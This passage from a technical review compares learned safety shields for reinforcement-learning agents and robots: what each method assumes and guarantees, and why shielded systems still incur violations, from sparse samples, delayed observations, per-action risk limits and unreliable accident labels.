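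Choosing among tested policies weakens the result further. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies, each with a true risk of 3% per run, and tests each one 100 times. A single policy has about a 5% chance of passing without an accident, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 62%. If the engineer picks that one and reports a risk below 3%, the report is wrong, and the 95% confidence level does not account for the selection. Testing the chosen policy again with new runs solves the problem.

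A test in a simulator also needs an argument that links the simulator to the real system. Suppose a shielded robot completes 10,000 simulated runs of 100 steps without an accident, so its risk per run in the simulator is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. If the simulator's probabilities at each step are within η = 0.01% of the real ones, the error over 100 steps adds at most one percentage point, and the bound on the real risk is 1.03%. Nearly all of that bound comes from the simulator's error, which further test runs do not reduce.

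For continuous motion, the closeness bound may not help at all. If a simulator without randomness places the ball a millimetre from its real position, the total variation distance between the two positions is 1, the largest possible value, even though the difference hardly matters. An engineer can instead use a containment argument, enlarging the model to include all positions within a millimetre.

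### The cases compared

The table lists what each method requires and what its theorem establishes for the real system. "Data collection" means the period when the method gathers data for its model.

| Method | Known beforehand | Learned | Untried actions | Guarantee for the real system | Covers data collection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waga and colleagues | Which facts matter for safety; no hidden randomness | A deterministic automaton | Count as safe | No violations once the automaton contains every real behaviour, with no bound on when that happens | No |
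| *Automata Learning meets Shielding* | Which facts matter for safety | States, transitions and probabilities | Count as harmless in training and as unsafe afterwards | None from finite data | No |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Abstract states; the graph or a minimum probability; a simulator | Intervals for the probabilities | None, because the simulator tries every action | With 95% confidence, a limit on the risk of a whole run | No, but it covers training |
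| Galesloot and colleagues | The graph; unsafe states; a log | Intervals for the probabilities | Worst case | With about 90% confidence, a limit on the risk after each action, if some action in the state meets it | No, the log already exists |
| Brorholt and colleagues, adaptive shield | The graph; unsafe states | Estimates or intervals, during training | Worst or best case, depending on the setting | None with the default intervals; with PAC intervals, 90% confidence in each model separately | No |
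| Grid shields for hybrid systems | A simulator; a bounded grid | Transitions between cells | None, because the simulator tries every action in every cell | None from the construction; a test bound for one policy in the simulator | Not needed, because the data are simulated |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, latent world model | A signal that reports violations | A neural network that predicts future states | The network extrapolates | An accurate risk estimate if the model is close to the truth in every state, which nobody can check | No |
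| Fulton and Platzer | Candidate models with proofs, at least one of them accurate | Which candidates are wrong | Allowed only if safe under all remaining candidates | No violations, if a safe action always exists | Yes |
| Kwon and colleagues | Simulated data with varied physics | The robot's current dynamics | Prediction with an error margin | A limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps, if the margins hold | No, the first 100 steps have no margin |

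Only Fulton and Platzer's method protects the real system while still learning which model is right. This works because experts have written and proved all the candidate models beforehand, so the method only has to use data to choose among them. Most other methods let the real system make some of the mistakes they learn from.

### Shared assumptions

The theorems take the labels of unsafe states as given, and tests use the same labels to count accidents. Suppose a warehouse robot bumps into a shelf in 6% of its turns at a certain corner, but its collision sensor registers only 80% of the bumps. The measured risk is 4.8%, so a shield with a 5% limit allows the turn. More data only narrow the interval around this wrong value.

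Accurate labels can also leave out a danger. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate their labels with a self-driving car that must avoid collisions and stop at red lights. A car that always meets this specification can still drive much too fast. Analysing the model cannot reveal this gap, because the guarantee covers only the specification.

The model must also include any part of the past that affects the risk. Suppose a robot's brakes fail in 1% of stops when cold and in 9% after several hard stops in a row, and the model has no variable for temperature. An engineer who tests each stop separately, with cold brakes, gets an interval that narrows around 1%, which is too low for a robot that brakes hard repeatedly. The closeness argument also fails, because a distance measured with cold brakes is not the largest distance. Testing the whole system avoids this problem if the test runs are as long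 as real ones, because the brakes then heat up during the test too.

The last shared assumption is that the environment does not change after data collection. Brorholt and colleagues state it explicitly for their adaptive shield. If the probability of an accident rises by 0.1 percentage points per step after the model is complete, the risk over 100 steps can rise by up to ten percentage points under the hη bound.

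The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tolerates some change, because their adversary may choose a different distribution after every history. Their proof still holds if the probabilities vary over time or depend on a hidden cause such as brake temperature, provided that they always stay within the learned intervals. More data narrow these intervals, which makes the shield less restrictive but also less tolerant of change. After 100 trials on the ice with ten slides, the interval for the slip probability reaches up to 17.6%, so the proof still applies if frost raises the probability from 10% to 15%. After 10,000 trials with the same share of slides, the interval reaches only 10.6%, and the proof no longer covers that change.

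## Reported safety violations and their causes

The theorems establish what a shield guarantees when its model meets certain conditions. Experiments show what happens when the model doesn't meet them, but accident counts alone are not enough to blame the model. A shield with an exact model also allows accidents if its risk limit is above zero or its rule for blocking actions is too loose.

### Point estimates from too few samples

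Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran the clearest comparison. Besides their robust shields, they tested two shields that limited risk in the same way and differed only in their models. One used the true probabilities, and the other used point estimates, the observed frequencies (maximum-likelihood estimates).

With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield frequently failed to meet the required safety level, although its agents often earned high rewards, for example in Pac-Man. The team published these results as curves, without a table of values.

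The grid with bombs shows how such failures can arise. In 10% of moves, the environment replaces the agent's action with one of the four others, so a move along a row of bombs ends on a bomb with probability 2.5%. If the shield samples that move ten times on each tile, the samples include no accident on about 78% of tiles, and the shield treats the move as harmless there. On the other tiles, the samples include at least one accident, so the shield estimates a risk of 10% or more, which is too high. The estimates are right on average, but the shield steers the agent towards the tiles where they are too low.

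The accepted risk in this environment is 50%. A shield with the exact model would stop the agent after 27 moves beside bombs, but a shield whose model treats these moves as harmless sets no limit. The probability of hitting a bomb within 100 such moves is 92%. With 100 samples per action, 8% of the tiles beside bombs appear harmless, and with 1,000 samples practically none do.

The same selection effect distorts the shield's estimate of the safest action. Suppose four actions each have a true risk of 10%, and the program samples each one ten times. There is an 82% chance that at least one action shows no accidents, in which case the shield estimates that the agent can avoid the danger completely. The same error can produce high rewards, because the shield allows high-reward actions that it should have blocked.

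With only 45 evaluation episodes per measurement, a shield can also miss the required safety level by chance. In Pac-Man, a shield whose true risk is exactly the accepted 5% has a 39% chance of at least three violations, which would put it below the required 95%. In the grid with medics, where the limit is 1%, a shield exactly at the limit has a 36% chance of at least one violation, which is enough to miss the required level. A single result below the required level is therefore weak evidence that the shield's true risk exceeds the limit. The finding is credible because the team saw it repeatedly and because statistical theory predicts it.

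Three seeds also give at most three independent sets of samples for each sample size. Whether a point-estimate shield is safe depends on which samples were drawn, so measuring how often it fails would take dozens of shields, each built from new data. The experiments show that such failures are common at small sample sizes, but not exactly how often they occur or how large they typically are.

When the data are too few, the robust method often produces no shield, which warns the user of the problem. The point-estimate method can produce a shield from ten samples per action with no sign that anything is wrong.

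### Errors that more samples may not fix

Some model errors come from the structure of the model or from how the program collects its data. One grid shield for the bouncing ball allowed an unsafe run because its simulations had missed a possible jump. Waga and colleagues suspect that wrong merges explain why their shield lowered the final safe rate in GridWorld. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* suggests that the learned MDPs may have had gaps on the largest zigzag map. In the aircraft environment of Brorholt and colleagues, the shield kept the agent away from manoeuvres it had rarely tried, so the model improved slowly where improvement was most needed.

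Only the first explanation was tested directly, by adding sample points, which removed the unsafe runs. The others are plausible interpretations by people who know their systems well.

### Late observations

A shield can also have a correct transition model but apply it to the wrong state. Sensor data always arrive with some delay, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second. If the shield ignores a half-second delay, it checks whether braking would have been early enough half a second ago.

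*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) includes the observation delay in the safety game. The shield receives an old state and keeps track of the actions sent since then. It uses these to compute every state the system could be in now, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. The program first solves the game without a delay, then for delays of one step, two steps and so on. After each round it removes the states from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety, because a longer delay cannot make them safe again. For two cars at an intersection, computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of half a second and 167 seconds for a delay of one and a half seconds.

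The shields were tested in the driving simulator CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver. Their model erred on the safe side by deliberately overestimating the cars' acceleration and underestimating their braking. In the model, a car brakes at only 2 m/s², so it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The shields prevented every collision in the tested scenarios, and they braked earlier when delays were longer.

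In a scenario with pedestrians, the shield occasionally had no allowed action left. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to the model's rounding of distances and speeds. No violation followed, probably because the model assumes weaker brakes than the simulator has, which left a safety margin. They don't state how much the model's acceleration and braking differ from the simulator's, and none of the driving tests uses a shield that overestimates the brakes. The experiments therefore support building in a margin, but they don't show how large a model error it can compensate for.

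### Corrections that make the model wrong

Control engineers use safety filters, which resemble shields but correct continuous signals such as a motor's thrust. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes how a filter can push a system into conditions that the filter's model does not cover. When a controller heads for the boundary of the safe region, the filter pushes the system back. The controller then approaches the boundary again, and the signal starts to switch rapidly back and forth, which is called chattering.

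The filter's guarantee depends on a model and a bound on the model's error, both of which come from recorded data. If the recordings contain no rapid switching, the true error near the boundary may exceed the bound, and the system can then violate its constraints. The paper's remedy is to plan corrections over a longer horizon.

A test of the model's accuracy under ordinary operation would miss this error, because the error appears only when the filter intervenes. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that a similar conflict between their two policies made the rewards in Safety Gym unstable.

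### Changed conditions in simulation

A direct test would give a shield a dynamics model with a known error, such as friction that is 20% too high, and record accidents as the error grows. It would also include a shield with the correct dynamics. None of the studies in the table below does all of this.

| Study | What differed | Size of the model's error | Accidents with the shield | Comparison |
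|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Estimated probabilities | Random, depends on 10 to 20,000 samples per action | Often above the limit with few samples | Shield with the true model |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Acceleration and braking, in the safe direction | Not stated | None | Shields for different delays |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* | Length of the task | None | None in 100 runs | Unshielded policy, almost never safe |
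| Kwon and colleagues | Friction, mass, gravity and similar parameters | Changes as the shield adapts | Low, shown in plots | Other learning algorithms |

In the 2019 model predictive shielding study, an unshielded learned policy kept a cart-pole safe in every run of the original length but almost never in longer runs. The study presents this change in run length as a typical cause of failure in learned policies. The laws of motion stayed the same, so the shield's model was still correct. The experiment shows that a shield with a good model can protect a policy outside the conditions of its training, but it does not test a shield with a wrong model.

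Kwon and colleagues changed the physics, but their shield's error at any moment depends on how well it has adapted. So their results cannot show how many accidents a given error in friction causes.

### A shield on a physical robot

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a test on a physical Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in an indoor space. With the shield, the robot completed its task in 11 of 18 runs (61.1%) and never collided. Without the shield, it completed the same share of tasks but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%).

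If the shield had made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling among the unshielded runs would have been about 2%. The shield therefore probably did reduce collisions, but 18 shielded runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision risk of up to 15% per run.

The robot succeeded less often than in simulation, which the team attributes to drift in its position estimate and to noisy sensors. These errors affected the task inputs. The shield used a separate input, laser scanner measurements of the distance to nearby objects, so it did not need the robot's position. The team had verified beforehand which inputs were safe, leaving 22.9% of the input space uncertified. On the robot, the shield intervened in 7.8% of steps.

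This design avoids many model errors because the shield has less to model. Its guarantee holds only if the scanner is properly calibrated, and the trial did not include a miscalibrated one. The study also reports no figure for the difference between the simulator and the real room, so the amount of mismatch the shield tolerated is unknown.

None of these studies reports an accident with a shielded system in everyday operation. Their evidence comes from simulators and short trials, so the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of how shields would perform over months of use.

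### Accidents under an exact model

Some violations would occur even with a perfect model, most simply because the designer has accepted some risk. Pranger and Könighofer's slippery-cliff shields had exact models, but the agent still slid into the lava a few times. Even at their stricter limit of 0.1%, an agent that takes the full risk on each of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of an accident. Pranger and Könighofer use a limit of zero for another environment, in which an adversary chases the agent. With an exact model and a zero limit, an accident would point to a software fault.

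A shield can let the total risk over a run exceed the limit the designer set. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* gives an example with three decisions in a row, like those of a robot passing through three doorways. At each of the first two, the robot can take a safe path or a shortcut with a 10% risk of an accident. The third doorway carries a 10% risk whatever the robot does. The total risk is 10% without shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both.

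Suppose the accepted risk for the run is 20%, and the shield applies this limit to each action. At the first doorway, taking the shortcut and then behaving safely has a risk of 19%, so the shield allows it. At the second doorway, the shield no longer counts the 10% risk that the robot took at the first. It counts only the remaining risk, which is again 19% with the shortcut, so it allows that shortcut too. A robot that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 27.1%, even though each decision was within the limit.

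The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues fails in the same way. With c = 0.5, the shield allows the shortcut at both doorways because half of the shortcut's 19% risk is 9.5%, which is below the safest choice's 10% risk. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevents the robot from taking both shortcuts. If the robot survives the first, its budget falls from 20% to 11.1%, which is enough for the unavoidable 10% risk but not for the 19% that a second shortcut would require.

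The paper with the doorway example also measured the effect on four benchmarks with exact models: a corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. Its experiments used a greedy, a cautious and a random agent, each with three risk limits. One baseline was an additive threshold shield, which allows an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than a fixed amount.

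| Benchmark and agent | Limit for the run | Risk without a shield | Additive threshold shield | Shield built from histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, greedy | 1% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 1.0% |
| Battery, greedy | 20% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 9.7% |
| Battery, random | 5% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0.6% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Small drone map, random | 1% | 96.2% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
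| Large drone map, random | 5% | About 100% | 10.1% | 5.0% |

The additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. For the battery, it blocked nothing, even with a limit of 1%. This can happen when no single action adds much risk. An agent that adds one percentage point of risk at each of 65 steps ends with a risk of about 48%.

The last column shows one of the team's own shields. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The shield has to store the history of each run, which took up to about 390 megabytes in these tests, but it kept every agent within the limit.

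Jansen and colleagues' relative rule led to no accidents in these benchmarks because a completely safe policy exists in all four. The lowest risk is therefore zero, and the rule then allows only actions with zero risk. This is too strict in such environments, and the rule can be too loose when some risk is unavoidable.

Tracking past risk is not enough by itself. The same paper's optimistic shield also does this, but in the corridor with a 5% limit, the random agent's risk was still about 73%, practically the same as without a shield.

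Accidents can also happen when the shield is switched off after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that computes the risks of an agent's next decision while the agent performs its current task. The shield improved learning, but without it the finished policies violated safety more often than conventionally trained policies. A likely reason is that an agent that never experiences an accident does not learn to avoid one. The paper concludes that the shield has to stay active in the field. The random exploration steps of Brorholt and colleagues pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

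### Comparing with a shield that has the true model

A wrong model and a loose rule can produce the same number of accidents. Suppose a program has learned a model of the three doorways in which both shortcuts are harmless. The table shows the highest risk each shield permits when the limit is 20%.

| Rule | With the true model | With the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each action | 27.1% | 27.1% |
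| Budget for the whole run | 20% | 27.1% |

An experiment that tested only the shields with the wrong model would find a risk of 27.1% in both rows. In the first row, correcting the model would not reduce the risk, because the rule permits both shortcuts even with the true model. In the second row, the wrong model is the only cause. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to run the same rule with the true model in the same environment. Accidents beyond the limit in that run come from the rule, and any additional accidents with the learned model come from the model.

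Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues both include a run in which the shield uses the true model. In the aircraft environment, this shield was safer than the one using the learned model, which suggests that errors in the learned model contributed to the violations. Brorholt and colleagues also computed the average total variation distance between the estimated and true probabilities after each update. This error shrank most slowly in the aircraft environment, which supports the same explanation. However, the measurement is better as supporting evidence than as a test, because an average can hide a large error in the one state that matters.

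The comparison is limited because the agent trains separately under each shield and training runs can differ by chance, so each variant needs many repetitions. The agent can also have fewer accidents under a learned shield than under the one with the true model, as it did with the overly cautious PAC shield in the gravity environment.

Nobody has the true model for a physical robot, but an engineer can check the model in use against the accident record by adding up the accident probabilities it gave for each step the robot took. If they sum to 8 over a month and the robot had 9 accidents, the accidents fit the model, and the designer has to look at the limit or the rule. If it had 30, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, and the model is wrong. For each accident, the log should also record whether the shield was active, whether the fallback rule was in force, and the probability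 the model gave to what happened.

### What the counts leave out

Most of the experiments report a total number of violations or a rate per episode. A total for a whole training run combines accidents that happened before the model was accurate, during unshielded random steps, under the fallback rule and within the accepted level of risk. The adaptive and automata-based methods cannot avoid some accidents, because they learn from them what is dangerous. Without a breakdown by cause, a reader cannot tell whether better data, a stricter rule or less exploration would have prevented the accidents.

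Violation counts don't include cases where the model overestimates a danger, because these errors cause no accidents. They only lower reward, which has many other possible causes. A study could therefore report zero violations with a badly wrong model, and the same method might fail in an environment where the model underestimates the danger.

Averages can also be misleading if a study silently leaves out the cases in which its method produced no shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report these cases.

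Testing a shield in the simulator that supplied its model cannot reveal the simulator's errors, so the resulting gap is the hardest to notice. The Stretch 2 trial had only 18 runs, but it is valuable because it tested a shield outside the simulator.
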